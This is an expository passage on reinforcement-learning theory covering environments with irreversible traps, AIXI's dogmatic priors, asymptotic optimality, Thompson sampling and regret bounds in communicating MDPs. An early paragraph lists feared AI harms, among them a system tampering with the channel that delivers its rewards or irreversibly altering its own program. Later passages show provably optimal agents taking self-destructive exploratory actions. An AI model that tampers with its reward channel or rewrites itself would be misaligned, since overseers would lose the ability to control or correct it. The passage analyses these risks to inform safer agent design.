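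Another agent with a memory is enough to create a trap, even in an environment without physical hazards. Suppose the agent depends on a business partner who stops cooperating forever after the first insult. In one environment, the partner takes a handshake as a courtesy and its absence as an insult, and in the other it is the reverse. These two environments have the same structure as the heaven-and-hell pair. The partner needs only one bit of memory to record whether an insult has occurred, and the agent cannot return to the earlier state as long as nobody can erase that bit.

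The agent could repair the mistake if it could erase the partner's memory. But the partner may be a learner too, and the usual theory assumes that a learner keeps its whole history. Erasable memories would violate this assumption, while permanent memories make the environment irreversible.

Traps also matter for the theory of long-term planning. In a communicating MDP, a single mistake reduces total reward by at most roughly the diameter τ, so an agent with a long horizon can act first and learn from the result. When there are traps, the next action can permanently limit what the agent can attain, so it has to work out the consequences in advance. A theory restricted to trap-free environments therefore leaves out much of the reason to plan ahead.

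Many of the harms people fear from advanced AI are traps in this sense. A system might injure its user, tamper with the channel that delivers its rewards, or irreversibly alter its own program. Plaut and colleagues give the simpler example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Kosoy observes that most known methods with theoretical guarantees either assume that no mistake is fatal or accept many fatal mistakes during training, and that neither is acceptable in applications such as spacecraft and surgery. Training in a simulation avoids the problem only if the simulation captures everything that matters about the physical world.

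### Traps that the agent can detect in time

The proof of the lower bound requires two hypotheses that disagree about which action is fatal and that the agent cannot tell apart before it has to choose. The bound therefore does not apply to every prior that contains traps. If all hypotheses agree that action B is fatal, for example, the agent avoids it and loses nothing.

Suppose each environment in the pair has a sign that correctly shows the good action, and reading it takes one step with no reward. An agent that reads the sign first has a regret of 1 in both environments. Its regret per step is 1/T, which tends to zero as T grows, so a prior with only these two environments is learnable even though each contains a trap. Recognising which priors with traps are learnable is computationally hard in general.

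The universal prior includes two environments with false signs as well as the two with truthful signs. If the sign names A, either A is good and the sign is true, or B is good and the sign is false. After reading it, the agent still faces a heaven-and-hell pair, one step later. To trust the sign, the agent would need a prior that excludes the environments with false signs, or a reliable outside source.

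## Can the agent do without a regret bound?

The lower bound on regret does not prove that AIXI reasons badly. In the heaven-and-hell pair, AIXI takes the action that leads to heaven in the environment with the greater prior weight, so if it ends up in hell, it was unlucky. A Bayesian can therefore reject the demand for a regret bound and instead judge an agent by its expected reward under the prior, which AIXI maximises by definition.

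### The case for a fixed prior

Hutter himself hoped for more from AIXI. Leike quotes his 2005 claim: "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal." Hutter had several theorems to support this. Under one of them, as AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's future reward converges to the true value. AIXI may not learn what other policies would bring, because it sees only the consequences of its own actions.

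Kosoy has proposed building the theory of intelligent agents on regret bounds. One critic would prefer something like AIXI, an agent with one fixed prior and no guarantee over a broad class of environments. The critic argues that evolution could produce an animal that runs such an agent, by trying out many simple priors and keeping those that work. The animal would do well in this world, even if it would fail in many others. The critic concedes that specifying the right prior directly seems hard, and thinks learning theory can help people choose one but will probably not deliver an algorithm that anyone should trust with big decisions.

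So the Bayesian defence depends on the prior being good. An unlucky choice of universal machine can make the universal prior a bad one, even though it rules out no computable environment.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a universal prior that makes AIXI follow almost any policy one likes. They call it the dogmatic prior, because fear of hell keeps the agent faithful to an arbitrary doctrine. The construction has five steps:

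1. Pick a computable policy π, such as "always pull arm B", and a small threshold ε, say 0.01. Let ξ be the mixture of all environments under an ordinary universal prior.
2. Define an environment η that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent does what π would do. After the first deviation, η pays 0 for ever. Because π is computable, η belongs to Hutter's class.
3. Form the new mixture ξ′ = ½ · η + (ε/2) · ξ. Every environment keeps a positive weight, so the new prior is still universal.
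4. Let the agent follow π for a while. Both η and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes' theorem leaves their ratio at 1 to ε. The weight of η stays at 1/(1+ε), or about 99%, however long the agent lives.
5. Compare the options. Staying with π is worth as much as it would be under ξ, because both parts of the mixture agree about it. A deviation earns nothing in η and at most 1 per step otherwise, so it is worth at most ε/(1+ε), or about 0.0099.

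AIXI therefore follows π whenever it expects π to bring more than 0.01 per step, and deviates only when it has almost nothing to lose. Until it deviates, it cannot get the evidence that would refute the threat.

A dogmatic prior can cause harm even if the true environment contains no trap. In the bandit whose arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, an AIXI that is dogmatic about the worse arm pulls it forever if ε is small enough, and loses an average of 0.2 per step. Leike and Hutter also consider an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets every third bit right, the dogmatic AIXI averages 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would average 1/2. The threat of a trap works on any agent that cares about rewards beyond the next one.

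The change of machine is small when measured in bits. The machine behind the dogmatic prior can run any ordinary program with about −log₂ ε extra bits, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. Seven extra bits would matter little for pure prediction. The number of extra bits the ordinary machine needs to run the dogmatic machine's programs depends mainly on the complexity of π and of the ordinary machine.

If the agent has a finite lifetime of m steps, for every policy there is a universal prior under which only that policy is optimal. Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior, under which all policies are equally good for AIXI. The universal machine that defines this prior reads the first m bits of each program as a key and uses the key to flip the agent's actions before passing them to the rest of the program. Averaged over all keys, every sequence of actions has the same consequences.

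These results also affect Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by its expected reward under a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score when it and the test use the same universal Turing machine, but with a dogmatic prior it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a test that uses a different machine. For any computable policy, even "do nothing", and any ε > 0, some universal prior gives the policy a score within ε of the maximum.

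The dogmatic prior is hard to rule out as unnatural because no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural universal machine, though Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind this prior are unnatural. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how briefly they can simulate one another, and proved that the stationary distribution he was looking for does not exist. One could also require short translations to and from some reference machine, but then the choice of reference machine needs a justification. The dogmatic prior shows that being Bayes-optimal under a universal prior excludes very little by itself, though it does not show that a typical universal prior behaves this badly.

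### Why Pareto optimality does not help

Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal under any universal prior, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This criterion compares policies in each environment separately instead of averaging over the prior.

Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy dominates it by doing at least as well in every computable environment and better in some. Take any policy π and any rival that gets more reward than π in some environment. The two must choose different actions after some history h. We can then construct an environment that reproduces h and afterwards gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the action π would take after h, and 0 forever if it does not. This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only needs to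 store h and one action. The rival does worse than π there, so it does not dominate π.

The proof reuses the heaven-and-hell pair, placing it at the point where the two policies first differ. The class contains so many environments that every policy is best in at least one of them. Even an agent that never does anything is Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality is no evidence in AIXI's favour.

### Why ask for a guarantee in each environment?

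One of Kosoy's three reasons for wanting more than good average performance is computational. Approximating Bayes-optimal behaviour seems feasible for some learnable classes but not in general, although she has no proof. If she is right, learnability identifies the cases in which a real machine could approximate that behaviour.

Her next reason is that a theory of intelligence should explain why animals that learn outcompete those that rely on instinct, and how evolution produced general intelligence in a rather narrow range of surroundings. Both are easier to explain if intelligence works in most environments than if it only works on average over a vast collection of imaginary ones.

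Finally, she thinks a theory should not treat an agent's success in our world as a coincidence. People worry that a hostile AI would succeed in this universe, and its average success across other universes should neither reassure nor alarm them much. Bayesian agents with simple priors often do very badly in particular worlds because of what she calls Bayesian paranoia. If an agent finds it plausible that lifting its left arm leads to hell, it never lifts the arm and never learns otherwise. This is a dogmatic prior on a small scale, and it can arise without an adversary because the hypothesis about the arm is quite simple.

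She suspects that rationality includes some optimism. Early experimenters with electricity and chemical reactions arguably knew too little to be sure they would not destroy the world, but they went ahead, and the results were good. This record is weaker evidence for optimism than it seems, because nobody would be left to report an experiment that had destroyed the world.

The critic replies to the worry about coincidence that evolution selects the prior. This explains why a surviving animal has a prior that suits its world, but not why any simple prior suits the world at all. The critic came to grant that this needs an explanation that Bayesian reasoning does not supply, and Kosoy's case is strongest here. Her reasons make a guarantee desirable, but such a guarantee is impossible where the lower bound applies, so anyone who accepts her reasons needs a weaker one.

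### Three kinds of asymptotic optimality

One way to weaken the demand is to forgive the past. After each history, compare the discounted reward that the agent can expect from now on with the most that any policy could get from the same point. Scale both to lie between 0 and 1, and call the difference the gap. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its gap tends to zero in every environment of the class. The gap is random, so there are several ways to make this precise:

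- Strong asymptotic optimality: with probability 1, the gap itself tends to zero.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean: the expected gap tends to zero.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: with probability 1, the average of the gaps up to time t tends to zero.

The strong kind implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. The made-up patterns below show the differences. In each, the gap is 1 at the steps named and 0 at all others, and the random events are independent.

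| Steps with a gap of 1 | Strong | In mean | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, … | no | no | yes |
| Step t with probability 1/t | no | yes | yes |
| All steps from 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, with probability 1/n for each n | no | yes | no |

In the last row, bad blocks become rarer but never stop, and each one takes up half of the agent's life so far, so the average gap keeps returning to at least about 1/2.

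All three kinds allow the agent to waste any finite stretch of time. Leike notes that the agent can be arbitrarily lazy at first. But the criterion does not depend on a prior, and some agents satisfy it in the class of all computable environments.

### Thompson sampling

The simplest of these agents uses a method that William Thompson proposed for bandits in 1933. AIXI plans against the whole mixture at once, whereas Thompson sampling bets on one environment at a time:

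1. Draw one environment at random from the current posterior, the prior as updated by the history.
2. Follow the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, which is the number of steps that carry all but a small share ε_t of the remaining discount weight.
3. Update the posterior and start again, with ε_t shrinking towards zero over time.

With γ = 0.99 and ε_t = 0.01, the agent follows each draw for 459 steps. It does this because some plans yield reward only after many steps, and an agent that made a new draw at every step might never complete one.

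*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore et al., 2016) proves that a Thompson sampling agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments that contains the true one, with or without traps. It also proves that regret is sublinear in environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

With probability 1, the posterior weight of the true environment μ does not tend to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it. In the long run, a drawn environment ρ very probably agrees with μ about what happens under the policies that the agent might use. Let π_μ and π_ρ be the optimal policies for the two environments. From the current history onwards,

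value of π_μ in μ ≈ value of π_μ in ρ ≤ value of π_ρ in ρ ≈ value of π_ρ in μ.

The two approximations hold because the environments agree, and the inequality holds because π_ρ is the best policy for ρ. So π_ρ, the policy the agent follows, is nearly as good in μ as the best policy for μ.

The theorem gives no rate, and the wait can be very long. In the button example where hypothesis C had a weight of 2^(−30), the Bayes-optimal agent never pressed C at a horizon of a billion steps. Thompson sampling eventually draws hypothesis C, but this takes about a billion draws on average. At 459 steps per draw and one step per second, that is more than 15,000 years.

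Thompson sampling can also do much worse than a Bayes-optimal agent in the short run. Leike and colleagues describe a set of bandits in which arm 1 always gives a reward of 1 − ε, one unknown arm among n others gives 1, and the rest give 0. With n = 100, ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls arm 1 throughout and has a total regret of 0.1. Thompson sampling searches for the best arm and has a regret of about 50.

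It also falls short of strong asymptotic optimality. In an example with a path that may open at some unknown time, the agent has to check the path infinitely often. It finishes each check it starts, even though turning back would be better. With γ = 0.9, each such check puts the agent at least 0.045 below the optimal value.

Other agents add exploration to a Bayesian learner more directly. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp explores whenever it expects to gain more information than a set threshold, and it is weakly asymptotically optimal if the horizon does not grow too fast. Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in such general classes, but Leike and colleagues left open whether a randomised agent could be. Cohen and colleagues report that a later agent, Inq, is strongly asymptotically optimal with the usual geometric discounting.

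### Why an agent in a trap counts as optimal

The gap compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation. In hell every action gives reward 0, so the best policy does no better than the agent and the gap is zero. In the heaven-and-hell pair, every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal because actions after the first step make no difference, but the agent's regret may still be T, the largest possible.

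The criterion thus gives the agent no reason to avoid traps and also pushes it into them. Leike and colleagues note that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap because it might contain treasure. With the dogmatic prior at ε = 0.01, about one Thompson sampling draw in a hundred comes from the part of the mixture without the threat. If the policy for that draw deviates from π, the agent deviates too. This frees the agent from the dogma if the threat is empty and sends it to hell if the threat is real, and both outcomes count as success under the theorem.

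Leike and Hutter make a similar complaint about BayesExp, which has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

### Exploring until destruction

Cohen and colleagues formalize this complaint as a theorem. They assume that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments and that the true environment μ is computable. They also assume that μ contains no heaven, meaning that with probability 1, the agent's expected reward does not approach the maximum of 1. Single rewards of 1 may still occur infinitely often. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

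An event is accessible if a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which the agent could cause the event, with at least some fixed probability, by following a fixed computable plan for a fixed number of steps. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or loses every such opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation and compare it to a mental hospital that keeps pens away from its patients because they could harm themselves with one.

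The proof shows that the agent tries everything infinitely often. Suppose a red button stays within reach and the agent has pressed it n − 1 times. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like μ until the nth press and then gives a reward of 1 at every step. If the agent never presses again, its experience is the same in both environments. But in the second environment it could have had a value of 1 at any time by pressing the button, while its actual value stays below 1 because μ contains no heaven. The gap would not tend to zero, which contradicts the assumption that the agent is asymptotically optimal. So the agent presses an nth time, and the argument works for every n.

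It makes no difference how improbable the promised heaven is. If each press destroys the agent with probability 1%, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 presses and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Its chance of surviving infinitely many presses is zero.

Cohen and colleagues prove the same result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents when the opportunities recur in a positive share of all steps. They do not prove a version for optimality in mean, the property that the 2016 theorem establishes for Thompson sampling. They say that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything, even where a heaven exists. But they describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, which the 2016 paper leaves open, so the claim is less clear for Thompson sampling than for the other two.

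The definition of "incapacitated" is broader than the word suggests. It covers a chess program that cannot destroy itself, though such a program has lost nothing, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. It would also cover an agent in perfectly safe surroundings. The word fits an advanced agent in the physical world, where nearly every useful ability includes the ability to harm oneself. The theorem also gives no time by which the destruction must happen. Still, the result is more discouraging than the lower bound on regret, because asymptotic optimality is a far weaker requirement than sublinear regret. In a formulation he credits to Toby Ord, Leike says that in environments without recovery, an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

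### Why AIXI escapes, and what it gives up

AIXI is an exception because it is not asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau proved that no Bayes-optimal agent over a class containing all computable environments is asymptotically optimal, whatever its prior. For each such agent, there is an environment in which the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value is exactly 1/2 from some time on. He calls this the "good enough" effect, since the agent eventually decides that its current strategy is good enough and that further exploration is not worthwhile.

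Cohen and colleagues illustrate the effect with two actions. Action 0 always pays 1/2. Action 1 pays 0 before some unknown time i and 1 from then on, but with prior probability 1/2 that time never comes. The discount is 0.9. Trying action 1 at the very start is worthwhile: a policy that tries it once has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying. Suppose the agent tries again at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the change never comes is now 102/103. Another trial is worth at most

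102/103 · 0.45 + 1/103 · 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than the 0.5 from action 0. The agent therefore stops exploring at some point. If the change comes after its last trial, it earns 1/2 per step for ever when it could have had 1.

This example has no traps, so caution only saves the agent the reward it would lose on the trials. In a dangerous environment, caution may keep the agent alive, but only from dangers to which its prior gives enough weight. A bad prior can also make it avoid harmless actions. Changing the universal machine cannot remove the gap, because Orseau's result holds for every universal machine.

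The 2026 papers by Kim and Lee and by Genewein and colleagues accordingly claim only that AIXI is optimal under its own prior, which falls well short of Hutter's universal optimality. Over the class of all computable environments, the criteria compare as follows:

| Criterion | Who satisfies it | What it promises in the true environment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimality | AIXI, for its own prior | Correct estimates, in the long run, of what its own policy earns | Whether another policy would earn far more |
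| Pareto optimality | Every policy | Nothing | Everything |
| Asymptotic optimality | Thompson sampling (in mean), BayesExp (weak), Inq (strong) | Near-optimal behaviour, eventually, from wherever the agent has ended up | How long this takes and what the agent has destroyed by then |
| Sublinear regret | No policy | A loss per step that tends to zero, compared with the best policy from the start | How fast the loss falls |

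An agent can do without a regret bound only if its designers trust its prior or do not mind where it ends up. Sublinear regret is the only criterion under which falling into a trap counts as a failure in the environment where it happens.

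## How can traps be excluded, and at what cost?

Most researchers avoid the problem of the heaven-and-hell pair by assuming that no mistake is fatal. Some assume that the environment resets to its initial state at fixed intervals. Others require that the agent have a way back from every state, or at least good prospects after every history. Each assumption removes environments from the class that the universal prior covers, and it is unclear whether anyone could actually remove them.

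### Restarting the environment

Suppose that an outside party resets the environment after every L steps. The agent keeps its memory, but nothing else carries over. Researchers call the L steps between two resets an episode, and they define the regret over N episodes as

Σ_k [max_π′ V(π′, μ, L) − V(π_k, μ, L)], for k = 1 to N,

where π_k is the policy that the agent follows in episode k. Each episode begins a new comparison from the initial state. An agent that falls into a trap therefore loses at most L, and in the next episode it is level with the best policy again.

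In the heaven-and-hell pair with L = 100, a wrong first action adds 100 units of regret. The agent then knows which action is good, so its total regret stays at 100 however many episodes follow. Over N episodes, its loss per step is 1/N. If N = 1, the agent's whole lifetime is a single episode, and the loss per step is 1.

If every episode restarts the same environment, the class of all environments, computable or not, is learnable. With finitely many actions, observations and rewards, there are only finitely many deterministic policies for an episode of L steps. The agent can treat each policy as an arm of a bandit whose reward is the total reward of an episode. But even with two actions and two possible responses from the environment, a ten-step episode has 1,023 situations in which the agent may have to choose, and hence 2^1023 policies.

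In an MDP with S states and A actions, the agent can apply what it learns from one policy to others, so the regret bounds are far better. For episodes of length L and T steps in total, *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) cites a lower bound of order √(L·S·A·T) and presents an algorithm whose regret is within a factor of √L of that bound, up to logarithmic factors. Making the episodes 100 times as long while keeping T fixed raises the lower bound tenfold.

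Resets are realistic for a board game or a simulator, but not for a city. They also change which behaviour is best. Suppose that staying put gives a reward of 0.5 per step, while jumping off a cliff gives a reward of 1 once and then nothing. In an episode of 100 steps, the best policy stays put for 99 steps and then jumps. An agent with zero episodic regret has learned this policy, and in a world without resets it would receive no further reward after the jump.

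Under another definition of regret, an agent can fall into a trap and still have low regret, even without resets. This definition compares the agent with the best policy from the states that the agent itself visits, much as asymptotic optimality does. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) criticises it with an extreme case. If the discount is 0, any agent that always takes the highest immediate reward has zero regret, although it may never reach the states where the high rewards are.

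### Communicating MDPs

Jaksch and colleagues instead compare the agent with the best policy over one uninterrupted life. They assume a communicating MDP with diameter τ. Their algorithm, UCRL2, is optimistic and works in phases:

1. From its records, the agent estimates the average reward and the transition probabilities of every action in every state.
2. It considers all MDPs that are statistically compatible with these estimates. With high probability the true one is among them.
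3. Among these MDPs it finds the one that allows the highest average reward, together with a policy that achieves it almost exactly.
4. It follows this policy until it has used some action in some state as often in this phase as in all earlier phases together. Then it returns to step 1.

This algorithm achieves the diameter bound that Leike cites. In full, it limits the regret after T steps, with probability at least 1 − δ, to

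34 · τ · S · √(A · T · ln(T/δ)).

A rough calculation shows where the main factors come from. After n trials of an action, the estimated transition probabilities are off by about √(S/n) in total. The agent may therefore expect a better next state than it gets. Two states differ in value by at most about τ, so the loss per trial is at most about τ · √(S/n). Over n trials these losses add up to about τ · √(S·n). In the worst case, the T steps are spread evenly over the S·A state-action pairs, which gives S·A · τ · √(S·T/(S·A)) = τ · S · √(A·T).

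The lamp has two states and two actions. The table shows when the bound becomes informative for the lamp at δ = 0.01 and different probabilities that a press on red works.

| Chance that a press on red works | Diameter τ | Horizon at which the bound drops below T | Horizon at which it drops to 1% of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 10 | about 2 · 10⁷ | about 3 · 10¹¹ |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | about 3 · 10¹¹ | about 4 · 10¹⁵ |
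| 1/1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 4 · 10¹⁷ | about 5 · 10²¹ |

At one step per second, 4 · 10¹⁷ steps take about 13 billion years. Much of this time comes from loose constants in the proof, since any sensible program would learn a two-state lamp far sooner. But no algorithm can entirely remove the dependence of regret on the diameter τ. Jaksch and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, any S and A of at least 10, any sufficiently large τ and any T of at least τ·S·A, there is an MDP with diameter τ in which the expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(τ·S·A·T). Apart from constants and the logarithm, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √(τ·S).

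### Bias span

The diameter can overstate the danger because it also depends on states that are hard to reach but not worth reaching. Suppose that pressing a green lamp has a one-in-a-million chance of turning it violet, that violet gives the same reward as green, and that the agent can return from violet in one step. The diameter is at least a million, but the agent loses nothing by never seeing violet.

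The bias span is the largest difference in total long-run reward between starting in one state and starting in another, if the agent acts optimally. For the original lamp it is 9, because an agent that starts on red expects nine failed presses before the one that works. Adding violet does not change it. The bias span is never much larger than the diameter, since an agent in a bad state can reach a good one and loses at most one unit of reward per step on the way.

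REGAL, Bartlett and Tewari's variant of UCRL2, has a regret bound that uses the bias span instead of the diameter. According to Jaksch and colleagues, this bound requires the agent to know an upper limit on the span in advance. Without that knowledge, the factor S in the bound grows to S^(3/2). An agent cannot tell from its own experience whether a state it has never seen gives more reward than the states it knows, so it is natural that the better bound needs extra information.

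The span also shows that the choice of benchmark matters little here. Papers on communicating MDPs usually compare the agent with T times the best average reward per step. Boone and Gaujal (2025) note in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes* that the best policy's expected total reward differs from this figure by at most the bias span.

### Learning one fixed MDP

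In the lower bound of order √T, the MDP can differ for every horizon, with differences between policies just too small to detect in T steps. If the MDP stays the same as T grows, regret can grow much more slowly. Jaksch and colleagues prove an upper bound for UCRL2 of order τ² · S² · A · ln T / g, plus a constant that depends on the MDP. Here g is the gap in average reward between the best and second-best policies.

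*The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Boone and Maillard, 2025) proves the matching kind of lower bound. It applies to agents whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T in every MDP of a class. In a communicating MDP M, such an agent's regret is at least about K(M) · ln T for large T. For the bandit whose arms give reward 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, K(M) is about 2.5.

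Their example shows why the agent has to keep exploring. Ten states form two circles, and the average reward per step is 2 on the inner circle and 1 on the outer one. A second MDP has the same inner circle, but the average reward on its outer circle is 2.1. An agent that stays on the inner circle cannot tell the two MDPs apart. Because rewards are noisy, it has to keep returning to the outer circle, with the number of visits growing like ln T. This is possible only because the agent can always travel back.

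A bandit agent can try any arm at any time, but an agent in an MDP may first have to pass through other states, and the constant K(M) includes the regret it incurs on the way. Computing K(M) is at least as hard as solving NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

An algorithm with a good regret bound can still play badly for long periods. Boone and Gaujal observe that algorithms like UCRL2 continue to have periods of suboptimal play, and that these get longer as the agent ages. This happens because a phase ends only when some count has doubled, so an agent that has used an action a million times may have to use it another million times before it reconsiders. With a stricter rule for ending phases, Boone and Gaujal reduce the regret during such a period from linear to logarithmic for two classes of MDPs. The original rule does little harm if mistakes are easy to reverse,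 but it would be a poor choice for an agent that might be wearing out its machinery.

These results all assume a known, finite set of states, so they do not cover most environments in the universal prior, such as the lamp that responds only to prime-numbered presses.

### Recoverable environments

Leike and colleagues replace the diameter with a condition that applies to any environment, including those that depend on the whole history. Let V*(h) be the highest discounted reward that any policy can expect after the history h, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An environment satisfies the recoverability condition if

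sup_π | E_π*[V*(h_t)] − E_π[V*(h_t)] | → 0 as t → ∞.

Here h_t is the history up to time t, π* is the optimal policy, and the subscript shows which policy produced the history. Under this condition, an agent that behaves as badly as possible until time t and then switches to the optimal policy has almost the same prospects as one that behaved optimally all along. The heaven-and-hell pair fails the condition because the difference stays at 1 forever.

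It also fails for the ordinary lamp if the discount is fixed. With γ = 0.99, an agent on green can expect a value of 1 and an agent on red about 0.917. The difference of 0.083 is the same at every time t. For it to hold, the environment would have to allow faster and faster recovery, because the agent always looks about equally far ahead.

Leike and colleagues therefore recommend a discount under which the agent looks further ahead as it ages. Their example gives the reward at time t a weight of e^(−√t)/√t. At t = 1,000,000, 99% of the remaining weight lies within the next 9,200 steps or so, and at t = 100,000,000 it lies within about 92,000. Repairing the lamp still takes ten steps on average, which is a shrinking fraction of that period. With this discount, every communicating MDP with finitely many states satisfies the condition, even if the agent observes the state only partially.

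The prime-number lamp also qualifies if the horizon grows slightly faster, for example in proportion to t^0.6. Number theorists have proved that, for large t, the next prime is at most about t^0.53 away, so the fraction of the horizon needed to repair the lamp shrinks to zero as t grows.

### From recoverability to sublinear regret

Leike and colleagues prove that an agent has sublinear regret in μ if μ is recoverable and the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean. The weights of the rewards must be positive and decreasing, and the horizon must grow more slowly than t. If it grew in proportion to t, the agent could repeatedly spend a fixed share of its life so far on exploration. The proof compares the agent with an arbitrary rival:

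1. Asymptotic optimality means that, late enough, the agent does almost as well as anyone could from its own situation.
2. Recoverability means that the agent's situation is, on average, almost as good as the rival's.
3. Together, these facts imply that the rival can expect hardly more discounted reward from its own situation than the agent can from its own.
4. This holds at every late time t. By adding up the discounted comparisons for different t with suitable weights, one can cancel the discounting and obtain a comparison of plain total rewards.

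For any ε > 0, the last step gives a regret after m steps of at most

t₀ + ε · (m − t₀ + 1) + (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) · H_m(ε).

Here t₀ is the time after which the advantage in step 3 stays below ε, and H_m(ε) is the number of steps from time m needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the remaining weight. If we divide by m and let m grow, only ε remains, and it can be arbitrarily small.

The theorem gives no rate because it does not limit t₀. With ε = 0.01 and m equal to a billion, the agent loses at most about 1.1% per step if t₀ is a million, but the formula gives no information if t₀ is a trillion. Leike and colleagues doubt that concrete rates are possible for such large classes.

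The converse of the theorem is false. An agent that pulls the worse arm of a bandit at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has only logarithmic regret. But with a fixed discount, its value is below the optimum by at least a fixed amount at each of those steps, so it is not asymptotically optimal in mean. Without recoverability, even the policy that maximises discounted reward can have linear regret, because it may accept a permanent loss in exchange for an earlier reward.

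The theorem for Thompson sampling requires only that the true environment be recoverable, so the agent's prior can still contain traps. AIXI has no such guarantee, because a dogmatic prior can make it lose reward at every step even in an environment without traps. For a Bayes-optimal agent to have sublinear regret, both its prior and the true environment must be free of traps.

### Kosoy's bounds

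Kosoy has derived regret bounds that have a rate and also depend on the prior. Her first bound concerns deterministic MDPs without traps. It contains the entropy of the prior, which is the average number of bits the agent needs to identify the true hypothesis, and a number she calls the prediction dimension. This is the length of the longest series of questions about what an action does in a state such that no answer is determined by the earlier ones.

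This number can be small even when there are many states. Kosoy's example is a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell changes according to the states of its neighbours. With two possible states per cell, a rule that depends on three cells, and two actions for the agent, the prediction dimension is at most 2³ · 3 = 24. A grid of 100 cells has 2^100 states, so a bound that contains the number of states would be useless here.

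The agent uses Thompson sampling. In each episode it either loses little or learns a lot, and it cannot learn more in total than the entropy of the prior. With resets, its loss per step is therefore of order √(1−γ).

Without resets, the agent has to divide its life into episodes itself, each of length L. Each change of plan between episodes loses a bounded amount of reward, which adds a loss per step of order 1/L. The loss from learning is of order √(L · (1−γ)). The two losses are about equal at L = (1−γ)^(−1/3), where both are of order (1−γ)^(1/3).

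Her second bound allows randomness and restores the square root, up to a logarithmic factor. It is also proportional to the bias span, and it replaces the entropy with measures of the complexity of the set of hypotheses. A prior that puts nearly all its weight on a few hypotheses therefore gets no better bound than one that spreads its weight evenly.

| Setting | What the bound depends on | Loss per step, as a function of 1−γ | Value for 1−γ = 10⁻⁶, other factors left out |
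|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, with resets | entropy, prediction dimension, episode length | (1−γ)^(1/2) | 0.001 |
| Deterministic, no resets or traps | entropy, prediction dimension, cost of changing plans | (1−γ)^(1/3) | 0.01 |
| With chance, no resets or traps | bias span, three dimensions of the hypothesis set | ((1−γ) · ln(1/(1−γ)))^(1/2) | about 0.004 |

The second bound needs a stronger assumption about traps, which also rules out environments where the agent can lose long-run reward through bad luck alone. For example, a coin toss might send the agent to a good or a bad region forever, whatever the agent does, so that no action is a mistake.

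Both bounds assume a finite set of states, and the first does not apply directly to the universal prior because that prior has infinite entropy. The prior includes environments that contain a fixed list of n random bits. A program for such an environment needs about n bits for the list and at most about 2 · log₂ n bits to state its length. All lists of length n together therefore have a weight of at least 1/n², up to a constant factor. Identifying one of them takes about n bits, so they contribute about n · 1/n² = 1/n to the entropy. The sum of these contributions over all n, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is infinite.

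### Can anyone remove the traps from a universal prior?

Removing traps requires recognising them, which is impossible in general. For any computer program p, we can build an environment that runs p in the background, one step of computation per time step. At each time step, the agent can wait or press a button. Waiting gives a reward of 1. Pressing the button also gives a reward of 1 and has no other effect while p is running, but once p has halted, pressing it ends all rewards forever.

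This environment contains a trap exactly if p halts. It follows that no procedure can list all programs whose environments have no traps. If one could, we could find out whether any program p halts by running p while watching the list for the program of the environment built from p. Either p would halt or that program would appear on the list. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts.

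No algorithm can list all programs with traps either. Suppose pressing the button stops all rewards until p halts, and has no effect after that. Then the environment contains a trap exactly when p never halts.

Even a list that needs only one program for each trap-free environment cannot be computed, at least for environments that always produce an answer. Such a list could omit the first environment's program if p never halts, because a simpler program that always pays 1 behaves the same way. But given any computable list, one can construct an environment that pays 1 at every step and, at step n, shows an observation to which the nth environment on the list gives a probability of less than 2/3. This new environment is computable and has no trap, but it differs from every environment on the list.

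One can define a prior that gives zero weight to every environment with a trap. AIXI is incomputable anyway, so an idealised agent might as well use this prior. But someone trying to approximate the agent on a real computer would not know which hypotheses to drop.

Smaller trap-free classes are easy to list. For a finite MDP with known transition probabilities, a computer can check whether every state is reachable from every other. Another option is to take every program that always produces an output and add a reset after every L steps. Both approaches give up most of the generality that made the universal prior attractive.

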